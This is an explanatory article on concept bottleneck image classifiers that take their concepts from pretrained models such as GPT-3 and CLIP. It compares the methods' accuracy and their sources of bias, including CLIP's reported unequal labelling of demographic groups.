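# Concept bottleneck models without annotated concepts: how pretrained models supply the concepts, and the biases that come with them

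## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why build one without annotated concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an image on a set of human-readable concepts, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to class through layers of numbers without labeled meanings, so a radiologist who disagrees with its grade for a knee X-ray can't easily tell which findings to dispute. A CBM lets her see which findings produced the grade and change one that looks wrong.

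Researchers built early versions around 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks and gave it its present name. Their models need people to label which concepts are present in the training images. Few image collections have such labels, so since 2022 many researchers have built CBMs that take the concepts from large pretrained models instead.

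### The two-stage model

Write x for an image and y for its class. A concept extractor g turns the image into k concept scores, one for each concept, and a predictor f turns those scores into a prediction ŷ:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The predictor receives only the k concept scores, not the image, which is why the design is called a bottleneck. The extractor usually starts from a backbone, a pretrained network that turns an image into a vector of features. The predictor is usually a single linear layer, called the final layer. For each class, it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. The model predicts the class with the highest total.

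As an invented example, a model has two classes, orange and lemon, and three concepts. A concept looks present if its score is above zero and absent if its score is below zero.

| Concept | Score | Weight for orange | Weight for lemon | Adds to orange | Adds to lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange colour | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1.5 |
| yellow colour | −0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| citrus fruit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
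| Total | | | | 4 | −2 |

The model predicts orange, and the table also shows why. Most of the total comes from the orange colour, and the lack of yellow adds a little. "Citrus fruit" adds the same amount to both classes, so it would help to tell these fruits from a tennis ball but not from each other. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same pattern in a real model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In that model, "citrus fruit" had strong links to both classes, orange colours raised the total for orange, and yellow colours and limes raised the total for lemon.

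Now suppose the fruit was a lemon under orange light. A person who notices this can swap the two colour scores, so that orange colour gets −0.5 and yellow colour 1.5. The final layer recomputes the totals, and they reverse to −2 for orange and 4 for lemon. Correcting a concept score by hand for one image and letting the model predict again is called an intervention, and it needs no retraining.

An intervention changes a concept's score inside the classifier. This shows how the prediction responds to the score, but not what would happen if the underlying fact changed. In an example from Koh and colleagues, inducing swelling in a knee would not give the patient arthritis, but a CBM can still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction.

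### Three ways of training it

Training in the original design needs three things for each example: the image x, its true concept values c and its class y. One loss, L_C, measures how far the concept scores fall from the true concept values. Another, L_Y, measures how far the prediction falls from the true class. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The predictor learns from true concept values, although in use it will receive the extractor's scores.
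- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f on its scores, by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and as λ grows without limit it approaches sequential training.

They tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical concepts. The other was to identify a bird's species, out of 200, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The bottleneck models did no worse on the X-rays than a network trained without concepts. Their root mean square error was 0.418 for sequential and joint training and 0.435 for independent training, against 0.441 for the ordinary network. They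 were less accurate on the birds, where the independent and sequential models named the wrong species about 24 percent of the time and the joint model 19.9 percent, against 17.5 percent for the ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues then simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independently trained model did best, as expected, since its predictor had been trained on true values. One joint model with a very small λ predicted grades slightly less accurately when given the true concepts. Its concept scores no longer matched the findings they were named after very well, because training had adjusted them to help predict the grade. Later writers call one form of this problem leakage, where a concept score carries information about the class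 that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

A CBM can also be more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's test error was 62.7 percent, and the joint CBM's was 48.2 percent. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the extractor saw it against many backgrounds and was less likely to rely on any one of them. Koh and colleagues add that the gain depends on the concepts chosen, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set to help.

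### What the labels cost

The bird photographs come from CUB, the dataset that most work on CBMs uses. To build it, Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) took 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and borrowed 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then answered 28 questions about each photograph, such as what colour the bird's belly is. Their answers, about 330,000 in total, fill in nearly 3.7 million attribute labels.

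The labels were still too noisy to use directly. According to Koh and colleagues, each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red while another called it "rufous", a reddish brown. So they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then dropped every attribute found in fewer than ten species after the vote, leaving the 112 that later studies commonly use.

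The vote removes noise, but it also removes differences between individual birds. Males and females of a species can look different, as can young and adult birds, and a branch may hide the wing altogether. Every image of a species still gets the same 112 "true" concept values, which matters whenever CUB is the standard for judging other concept scores. Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that CUB's images overlap with ImageNet's, so a network pretrained on ImageNet or on other Flickr images may already have seen some of the test photographs.

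Crowdworkers can recognise a wing, but labelling the knee X-rays took radiologists, who looked for features such as sclerosis of the tibia in 36,369 images from 4,172 patients. A single radiologist labelled most of the concepts. Koh and colleagues started with 18 concepts and discarded eight because each was absent from at least 95 percent of the training images, which left too few positive examples for the model to learn from.

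They list the need for annotated concepts as a drawback of their method, but also point out that the annotations can reduce the amount of data needed. On the X-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. If a doctor has to look at each image anyway, adding a few labels may cost less than recruiting more patients. That argument works for a hospital with a settled grading scheme and a budget, but does little for someone who wants to classify 1,000 kinds of object or add a concept next month, since each new concept means going back through the images.

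Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) note in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that most applications have no concept labels. Training on class labels alone doesn't solve this problem. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that a CBM trained without any concept labels can learn concepts that are completely out of line with human ones. The concept scores still have to be tied to the words that name them, and if paying people to do this is too expensive, a pretrained model might do it instead.

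### The pretrained models

Two kinds of pretrained model recur in this work. One is the language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which takes text as input and produces text. It can list the visible features of a lemon without an image, because people have written about lemons.

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text together. The one that CBMs use most is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder E_I and a text encoder E_T, and both produce vectors in the same space. The similarity of an image x and a phrase t is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

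sim(x, t) = E_I(x) · E_T(t) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(t)‖)

The similarity between an image and a text runs from −1 to 1. In training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N texts. Training raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N combinations. Afterwards, one can compare an image with any phrase, including phrases that nobody has used as a label. Radford and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs this way, using only the class names, and matched the accuracy of a well-known network that had learned from 1.28 million labelled examples.

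CLIP is attractive for a CBM because the similarity it computes between an image and a phrase such as "orange colour" can serve as a concept score. But CLIP is trained only to pick out which text in a batch fits an image better than the others. A similarity of 0.25 therefore does not mean a 25 percent chance that the concept is present, and no fixed value separates "present" from "absent".

Other VLMs answer questions about an image, such as whether the object in it is orange, and the answer becomes a yes-or-no label. Debole and colleagues built a simple CBM this way with a version of LLaVA, an openly available model. A related model, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the part of an image that matches a given phrase.

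### Writing the list and scoring the image

A pretrained model can do two jobs in a CBM. It can write the concept list, the set of words or phrases that name the concepts. It can also act as the scorer, which supplies either the concept scores or the labels used to train an extractor to produce them. The literature calls a CBM "VLM-guided" when a vision-language model, rather than people, supplies the scores or labels. The name is slightly misleading because the concept list often comes from a language model that processes no images.

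In Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues used one model to list the concepts and another to score images on them. They gave GPT-3 the name of each class and asked for the features that matter most for recognising it. CLIP then scored the training images on the resulting phrases. The images influenced the list only afterwards, when the method used CLIP's scores to remove phrases that matched nothing in the training data. Debole and colleagues separated the two steps completely in their 2025 experiments, giving every model the same human-made list and changing only how it got its scores.

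Errors in the concept scores need a different repair from gaps in the concept list. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a photograph of a strainer that their model classified as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat. The concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70 although there was no hat in the photograph. When they intervened by setting that score to zero, the model predicted "strainer", so the list didn't need to change. They also mention pairs of snake species that differ only in fine patterns that are hard to put into words, and if the list has no phrase for such a pattern, there is no score to correct.

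Both jobs have drawbacks, even without human annotators. Phrases are so easy to generate that concept lists tend to grow, and Oikarinen and colleagues ended up with 4,505 concepts for ImageNet. *AnyBottle* (2026) argues that methods without annotation typically use more concepts than any task needs, which makes the model harder to inspect. Scoring images takes computation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) labels only up to 1,000 images per concept because labelling every image for every concept was infeasible.

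### Three meanings of "bias"

People who write about these models use "bias" for several things, and three of them need separate names.

A skewed concept list favours some kinds of concept and leaves out others. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the important features of each class, and also for the "things most commonly seen around" it. For a lemon, to take an invented example, GPT-3 might list a glass of water or a kitchen table. Such phrases can accurately describe typical photographs and still steer the classifier towards the object's surroundings.

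A scoring error is systematic when the scorer errs in the same direction on the same kind of image or phrase. Random errors tend to average out over many images, but a final layer trained on consistently wrong scores will fit its weights to them. Radford and colleagues found a likely source of systematic errors when they tested CLIP on surveillance images. CLIP picked the right description of a scene 91.8 percent of the time. When they added a description that was nearly right, such as one with a car of the wrong colour, accuracy fell to 51.1 percent, and CLIP chose the nearly right description in 40.7 percent of cases. It did little better than chance at detecting whether small objects were present. These weaknesses matter here because concept lists include many colours and small parts.

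A model treats groups of people unequally when its errors affect some groups more than others, whatever causes those errors. Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces using labels for race and gender, along with crime-related labels such as "thief" and non-human labels such as "gorilla". CLIP gave a non-human label to about 14 percent of the images of Black people, but to less than 8 percent of the images of any other group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5 percent of the images of men and 9.8 percent of those of women.

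The choice of words can cause or reduce this kind of harm even if the scorer stays the same. In the same test, CLIP gave 35 percent of children aged three to nine a crime-related or non-human label. When Radford and colleagues added the word "child" to the list of options, the figure fell to 4.3 percent.

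## Where does the list of concepts come from?

Koh and colleagues could rely on lists that radiologists and birdwatchers already used, but a CBM without annotated concepts needs another source. Researchers have tried taking concepts from a database of everyday facts, from a language model given the class names, from the images themselves, and from the internal features of a pretrained network. The final layer can only give weight to concepts on the list, so a bird's throat can't appear in an explanation unless a phrase on the list mentions it.

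### A knowledge graph

ConceptNet is a knowledge graph, an open database that connects everyday terms through named relations, such as "a cat has whiskers". *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) looks up each class name in ConceptNet and collects the terms connected to it through the relations HasA, IsA, PartOf, HasProperty and MadeOf. This gives parts such as "bumper" and "roof" for a truck, and broader categories such as "animal" and "canine" for a dog.

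The lookup produced 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 527 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It produced 822 for the task of recognising 20 kinds of object in everyday scenes from COCO-Stuff.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built models with 170 concepts from a separate collection of labelled images. The ConceptNet models were more accurate, scoring 83.3 percent against 77.7 on CIFAR-10 and 60.0 against 52.0 on CIFAR-100. The difference can't be attributed to the longer list alone, because the ConceptNet models also used CLIP's text encoder to represent each concept, while the others learned each concept from example images.

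A knowledge graph cannot supply concepts for a class it has no entry for. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-3's concepts with ConceptNet's in their own method. ConceptNet works best with common single words, so they split longer class names and looked up each part. For "great white shark", they added the terms related to "great", to "white" and to "shark". On four datasets, the change lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points. On the CUB bird dataset, accuracy fell from 74.31 percent to 2.19 percent, because ConceptNet could not supply concepts for names like "Groove billed Ani".

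The five relations also limit the lists, because they cover what a thing is, has and consists of, but not where people usually find it. The lists therefore include little about an object's surroundings, which is a drawback only if the classifier should use those surroundings.

### A language model and the class names

Oikarinen and colleagues preferred GPT-3 partly because it can respond to a name like "Groove billed Ani". They asked it for each class's important features, its usual surroundings, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the features include a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. Each request included two worked examples to show the form of the answer, and these examples were the same for every dataset. They ran each request twice and pooled the answers.

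The pooled list is long and repetitive, so four filters shorten it before training. The table below shows how they shortened one CIFAR-10 list that started with 177 concepts.

| What the filter removes | Reason | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases longer than 30 characters | Long phrases make explanations hard to read | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Phrases with a similarity above 0.85 to a class name | "It is a cat because it is a cat" explains nothing | "a cat", "truck driver" | 164 |
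| Phrases with a similarity above 0.9 to another concept on the list | Duplicates cost computation and clutter the explanation | "the ocean" (the list already had "the sea"), "4 wheels" | 154 |
| Phrases that CLIP matches only weakly with the training images | The model can't learn a concept that the images don't show | "a mechanic", "legs" | 147 |

The second and third filters measure similarity between phrases using CLIP's text encoder together with a sentence encoder. The fourth averages the CLIP similarity between a phrase and the five training images that fit it best, and removes the phrase if the average is below a cut-off (0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.28 for ImageNet). A fifth filter, applied after the model has learned to score the concepts, removed five more phrases from this list.

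The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that are missing from the images, yet it removed "legs" for a dataset that includes horses and deer. The filter only measures how strongly CLIP responds to a concept, so it can remove one that is present in the images but that CLIP recognises poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds weakly to CIFAR's low-resolution photographs, which is why they lowered the cut-off for that dataset.

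The models in the main experiments used other samples from GPT-3 and had 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, 824 for CIFAR-100 and 2,202 for the scene dataset Places365, compared with 4,505 for ImageNet. CUB has 200 classes but had only 211 concepts, because GPT-3 was asked only for important features for that dataset.

The filters don't make the model more accurate, and Oikarinen and colleagues didn't expect them to. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.26 percent with all the filters and 86.56 percent with none. But the explanations were worse without the filters. The three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" also had a small positive weight.

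GPT-3's answers also vary from one run to the next. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a new list for ImageNet, average accuracy barely changed, from 71.95 percent to 71.89 percent. But the concepts behind individual predictions could be quite different, so two people who follow the same method may get the same prediction for a photograph with different explanations.

None of these filters checks whether a phrase describes something visible in an image, so some strange phrases remain. Oikarinen and colleagues plotted the final-layer weights for four randomly chosen classes in Places365, and the concepts include "good acoustics", "a menu with inexpensive items" and "the word 'bakery' in the name". The filter for duplicates also let through both "seats for legislators" and "rows of seats for legislators".

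### Choosing from hundreds of sentences

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) also starts from GPT-3 and class names, but it generates far more text and puts more work into choosing from it. Its method, LaBo, asks GPT-3 to describe each class's appearance, including its colour, pattern and shape. It collects 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 cents. A smaller language model then cuts the sentences into short phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest".

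LaBo removes class names by matching words. It changes "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" to "leaves of the flower are long and narrow", and deletes "a cake made of carrot" from the candidates for carrot cake.

From the candidates S_y for a class y, LaBo selects a smaller set C_y, by default 50 phrases. It looks for the set with the highest value of

F(C_y) = α Σ_{c ∈ C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{s ∈ S_y} max_{c ∈ C_y} φ(s, c)

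The first term rewards phrases that distinguish between classes. To compute it, LaBo takes the average CLIP similarity between a phrase c and the training images of each class, written Sim(y, c), and turns these averages into shares that add up to one:

p(y | c) = Sim(y, c) / Σ_{y′} Sim(y′, c)

D(c) = Σ_{y′} p(y′ | c) log p(y′ | c)

D(c) is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. In an invented example with two classes, a phrase that fits both equally has shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and a D of −0.69. A phrase with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has a D of −0.33, so LaBo is more likely to select it.

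The second term rewards coverage. It uses φ(s, c), the similarity between two phrases according to CLIP's text encoder. For every candidate, LaBo finds the selected phrase closest to it in meaning, then sums these similarities over all candidates. Once "orange beak" is in the set, "bright orange bill" adds very little, while a phrase about the feet adds more. The weights α and β balance the two terms.

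Checking every possible set of 50 would take far too long. A greedy procedure instead starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the phrase that raises F the most. Because the objective is submodular, meaning that a phrase adds less to a large set than to a smaller one inside it, this procedure comes within a constant factor of the best result.

Selection helps most when labelled images are scarce. Yang and colleagues averaged the accuracy over 11 datasets:

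| How LaBo chose the phrases | One training image per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| Most similar to the class's images | 54.6% | 84.9% |
| Coverage only | 59.7% | 85.6% |
| Distinguishing power only | 61.0% | 85.3% |
| Both terms | 63.0% | 85.7% |

Choosing the phrases that best fit a class's images did worse than choosing phrases at random, perhaps because the best-fitting phrases often fit other classes too. When all the training images were used, it hardly mattered how the phrases were chosen.

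The quality of the language model also hardly mattered when there were many training images. With one ImageNet image per class, accuracy was 51.1 percent using concepts from the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and 43.1 percent using concepts from a 2.7-billion-parameter version. With all the images, both reached 84.0 percent. A final layer trained on enough examples can evidently do well with a mediocre list, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are good.

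Yang and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to judge the phrases with the largest weights. Averaged over the datasets, the workers marked 4.8 percent of the phrases as non-visual and 8.0 percent as nonsensical, and 10.2 percent contained words they didn't know. For each phrase, they also looked at ten images of the class it was supposed to describe and picked the ones it fitted. On average they picked only 24.0 percent of the images, partly because some datasets have images too small to judge well.

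The selection step lowered workers' agreement with CLIP. They agreed that a phrase matched 14.1 percent of the ten images CLIP ranked highest for it, compared with 22.5 percent when LaBo chose its phrases at random. Yang and colleagues think this is because the objective favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match with images.

Their examples show the kinds of concepts that can get a large weight. The top three concepts for the Arctic tern included "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and those for the water lily included the fact that artworks depict it. The top three for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, included "generally not painful", and those for the Barberton daisy included a scientific name that belongs to the common dandelion.

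A phrase about breeding grounds can help to classify a photograph. CLIP learned from internet texts, which often mention facts that aren't visible in the image beside them, so a phrase about Greenland could match photographs of the right bird. Nothing in an objective based on CLIP's similarities would then rule the phrase out.

A list that starts from class names depends on the language model interpreting each name correctly. Given only "bishop of llandaff", GPT-3 wrote about a bishop, so Yang and colleagues added the word "flower". A deeper problem, which an extra word can't fix, is that the language model has no information about the particular dataset. If every lemon in a dataset came from one supermarket and sat in a green crate, GPT-3 might mention crates by chance, but nothing in the word "lemon" indicates that the photos contain a green crate. LaBo and Label-free CBM do use the training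 images later, but only to choose among phrases that GPT-3 has already written.

### Words that fit the images

*V2C-CBM* criticizes lists from language models because many of the phrases are wordy or impossible to see. One example is "very important bear", which was among LaBo's top three concepts for ImageNet's "ice bear" class. CDM, another method with a list from GPT-3, had "a note from Santa" in its top three for the same animal.

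Their alternative starts with common English words. It combines adjectives and nouns into phrases such as "red apple", adds longer ones such as "made of white fur", and drops any phrase that contains a class name. Images then decide which phrases stay:

1. CLIP searches a pool of 200,000 unlabelled photographs for those that best match each class name.
2. For each of these photographs, and for cropped and rotated copies, the method finds the five phrases that CLIP places closest to it. Phrases that seldom come up are removed, on the theory that they are either invisible or irrelevant.
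3. The method runs the remaining phrases against the training images of each class and keeps those that come up most often.

The phrases are shorter. For the ice bear, the top three are "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". "White bear" nearly names the class, and got through because the class name is slightly different. "White enclosure" describes the setting of the photographs, presumably a zoo. A list built from images can pick up this kind of cue, which is useful for finding out what a dataset contains but may also give the classifier a shortcut. The filter also misses some properties that can't be seen. One of the top concepts for the brambling, a kind of finch, is "common bird".

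When trained on all the images, V2C-CBM reached an average accuracy of 85.6 percent over ten datasets, compared with 85.2 percent for LaBo. With one image per class, LaBo was more accurate, at 63.0 percent to V2C-CBM's 57.8. He et al. attribute LaBo's lead to GPT-3's background knowledge, which can supply what a single photograph doesn't show, such as a bird's head hidden by a branch.

This method can only name concepts that its vocabulary can express. He and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, by removing every word that could describe food. Accuracy fell from 58.6 percent to 29.7 with one image per class, but only from 92.8 percent to 86.3 with all the images. The model trained on all the images still recognised most of the dishes, but its explanations couldn't mention food, so they would be of little use to a cook. The vocabulary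 came from the 10,000 most common English words, so specialists have a similar problem if the technical terms of their field aren't among them.

### Captions instead of a list

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) produces the list of concepts only after training. A vision-language model describes each image in words, and a second model learns to predict the class from the words alone. The list comes from examining which phrases the second model relied on.

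Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, writes the captions, following a fixed prompt to describe features such as colour, shape and texture without naming the object. It usually writes five captions per image, with different amounts of randomness so that the wording varies. A program then replaces any remaining class names or broader category names with a neutral phrase such as "the object". The text classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa, processes each caption separately, and the method averages the results.

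To find the concepts, Cagliyan and colleagues go back to the training images that the classifier got right. They first estimate which words in each caption affected the prediction, and use this to pick out candidate phrases. Then they erase each candidate w from its caption t and measure how far the total for the correct class, z_y, drops:

Δ(w) = max(0, z_y(t) − z_y(t without w))

They group phrases with similar meanings, add up the drops within each group, and rank the groups. This produces a list of concepts for each class, in the wording of the captions.

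Such a list can include a cue that nobody would guess from the class name. If the captions keep mentioning a green crate and the classifier uses it, "green crate" will appear on the list. When Cagliyan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase was connected with its bird species, the answer was yes for 92 percent of their phrases, against 86 percent for the concepts that an earlier method, VLG-CBM, took from a language model. When they replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with their own phrases, its accuracy on CUB rose from 75.79 to 76.25 percent, with only five concepts contributing to each prediction. The gain is small, but it shows that the phrases are usable outside the system that produced them.

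The text classifier reached 96.42 percent on CIFAR-10 and 76.92 percent on CUB. It reached 84.23 percent on Flowers-102, a collection of 102 kinds of flower, while several older CBMs score above 94 percent. Cagliyan and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons because the methods use different pretrained models.

They describe the design as free of leakage, because the classifier never receives the image or any numbers computed from it. This prevents one form of leakage, but another may remain. Qwen3-VL may recognise a species and then describe how it usually looks, including parts that the photograph doesn't show. Deleting the species name would not remove those details.

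Their test of interventions doesn't settle this either. In each of three datasets, they took the 20 classes with the most errors and added the top phrase for the correct class to every caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. They took the phrase from the class's list without looking at the photograph, so the test shows that the classifier responds to the phrase, whether or not it is true of the image.

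A concept list drawn from captions can't contain anything the captioning model leaves out. If Qwen3-VL fails to detect a faint stripe on a wing, or can't describe it, the classifier never gets that information, and analyzing the classifier can't recover it. The prompt narrows the list further, because it includes a checklist of features that a language model wrote from a short description of the dataset.

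### Discovery first, names second

The methods described so far start with words or need them before they can classify anything. Discover-then-Name (Rao et al., 2024) first looks for patterns in a pretrained network's activations, then for words to describe them.

It finds the patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the backbone's feature vector as a combination of entries from a large dictionary, using only a few entries for any one image. The network is trained to rebuild the original vector as closely as possible from those entries. Ideally, each entry responds to one recognisable thing, such as fur or a wheel, but it starts out as an unnamed number.

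According to He and colleagues, Discover-then-Name trains its autoencoder on CC3M, about three million captioned web images. It then names each entry in the resulting dictionary after the word from a large vocabulary that is closest to it in CLIP's vector space. The dictionary doesn't depend on the task, so it can be used for many datasets. In their comparison, the method reached 98.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 83.6 percent on ImageNet, about the same as LaBo.

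Cagliyan and colleagues criticise the naming step because each entry gets the nearest word in the vocabulary, even if that word is too general or the vocabulary has no suitable one. For the snake species that differ only in fine patterns, an autoencoder could well have an entry for the pattern, and the classifier could use it, but a label like "snake" wouldn't identify the pattern.

A large dictionary also leaves too many entries to check. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder as well, but adds its entries to the bottleneck one at a time, where the current model is failing. To find the failures, it trains an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, without a bottleneck, and treats it as a teacher. Each round then has four steps:

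1. Find the images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. Within those images, find the patches that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck.
3. Collect the dictionary entries that respond strongly to those patches in several images.
4. Add the entry that best accounts for the remaining difference, and retrain the final layer.

To do the fourth step, write R for the part of the teacher's outputs that a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far can't reproduce, and c_j for the responses of entry j to all the training images. The score of the entry is

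s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

The score is high if the entry responds strongly to the images where the bottleneck is still wrong. Dividing by ‖c_j‖ keeps an entry from scoring high just because its numbers are large. The rounds end when the bottleneck comes close enough to the teacher or stops improving.

On Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The finished model used 34 concepts and was 0.3 points more accurate than its teacher. The method used 166 concepts for the 102 kinds of flower. For seven kinds of skin lesion, it used 447 and was still 2.2 points less accurate than the teacher. Discover-then-Name stayed closer to its own teacher's accuracy on the lesions, but used about ten times as many concepts.

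The search helps keep the list short. When *AnyBottle* replaced it with random selection, the average list grew from 145 concepts to 231, and the gap to the teacher widened from 0.4 to 2.1 points. The final layer also uses the order in which the search found the concepts. It learns to predict from the first few, so it can stop early on easy images. One photograph of a gorilla needed two concepts to pass 90 percent confidence, while a harder one of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95 percent.

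The method can't add a concept that the autoencoder's dictionary doesn't contain, even if the teacher relies on it. It also reproduces the teacher's shortcuts. If the teacher recognises lemons by the green crate and the dictionary has an entry for crates, that entry is a good candidate for the list because it helps the bottleneck match the teacher's predictions. *AnyBottle* argues that a person is more likely to spot such a shortcut among a few dozen concepts than among thousands.

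A short list also makes more careful naming practical. *AnyBottle* uses an automated agent that runs experiments on each entry, for example by generating or editing images to see whether it responds to a colour or a shape, which would be impractical for a dictionary of 8,192 entries. The resulting names are still proposals that a person should check, and *AnyBottle* does not settle how to verify them. A discovered entry is scored before it is named, so its name may be wrong even when the classifier uses the entry well, whereas a phrase from GPT-3's lists has an intended meaning from the start that the score can be checked against.

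## How are concepts scored in an image and turned into a prediction?

Once it has a concept list, a CBM needs a score for each concept in every image. Most methods get these scores from CLIP. Some run CLIP on every new image, while others run it only on the training images and train another network to give similar scores. A few methods instead use a model that marks where a concept appears in an image or answers a question about the image. The choice affects which backbones a method can use, how much computation it needs, and which model's mistakes end up in the scores.

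### A direction for each concept

Post-hoc CBM starts with a trained network, whose backbone turns an image x into features f(x). For each concept i, the method looks for a vector c_i pointing in the direction the features shift when the concept is present.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found these directions in two ways. The first uses labelled examples. For a concept such as "stripes", they ran 50 images with stripes and 50 without through the backbone. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is the concept vector. The examples can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the task's own images.

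The second way needs no example images. CLIP's text encoder turns the word "stripes" into a vector, which becomes the concept vector. This method works only if the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, because other networks' features don't lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors.

In both cases, the concept score is the projection of the image's features onto the concept vector:

s_i(x) = f(x) · c_i / ‖c_i‖²

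Suppose images have only two features and the vector for "stripes" is (2, 0). An image with features (3, 1) scores 6/4, or 1.5, and an image with features (−1, 4) scores −2/4, or −0.5. The second feature doesn't affect the score because the concept vector's second component is 0.

The last step trains a linear layer to predict the class from the scores. With N_c concepts and K classes, training looks for the weights w that minimise

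average classification loss + (λ / (N_c K)) · (α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²)

The second part is a penalty on large weights, known as the elastic net. The term ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and pushes those that barely improve the predictions to exactly zero. The term ‖w‖₂² adds up their squares, which mainly discourages very large weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A layer with many zero weights is called sparse, and it is easier to read because each class depends on fewer concepts.

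Training changes only this last layer, so the method needs little data. On the CUB birds, Post-hoc CBM with labelled concepts reached 58.8 percent accuracy, against 61.2 percent for the network it started from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the original CBM design needed 20 times as many concept annotations for similar accuracy. However, their backbone had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so much of the learning happened before any concepts were added.

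### A residual for what the concepts miss

To make up for gaps in the concept list, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version, which adds a second predictor r that works on the backbone's features directly:

ŷ = g(s(x)) + r(f(x))

Here g is the layer that predicts from the concept scores. The method trains g first and freezes it, then trains r, the residual predictor, to correct the error that g leaves (the residual). Like g, r is linear, but its inputs are unnamed features, so people can't interpret its weights as they can g's.

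The table shows the results with CLIP concepts. The CIFAR figures are accuracies, and the COCO-Stuff figure is mean average precision, which suits images that contain several objects.

| Dataset | Original model | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.769 |

The residual recovers about three quarters of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at least 90 percent on the other two datasets. But it does this by bypassing the bottleneck, so part of each prediction doesn't depend on the concepts and is missing from the explanation.

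The residual can also weaken interventions. In the earlier example of a lemon under orange light, correcting the two colour scores changed the totals to −2 for orange and 4 for lemon. Suppose a residual had added 7 to the total for orange. The residual is computed from the image's features, which the correction doesn't change, so orange would still have the higher total, 5 to 4.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that this matters less in practice. They compared predictions with and without the residual, and found that it changed predictions when the concept-based predictor was wrong but not when that predictor was confident. Because the concept-based predictor g is frozen before the residual r is trained, a user can also remove r and check how well the concepts predict on their own. But they concede that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, which is also when a user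 would most like to know what the model is relying on.

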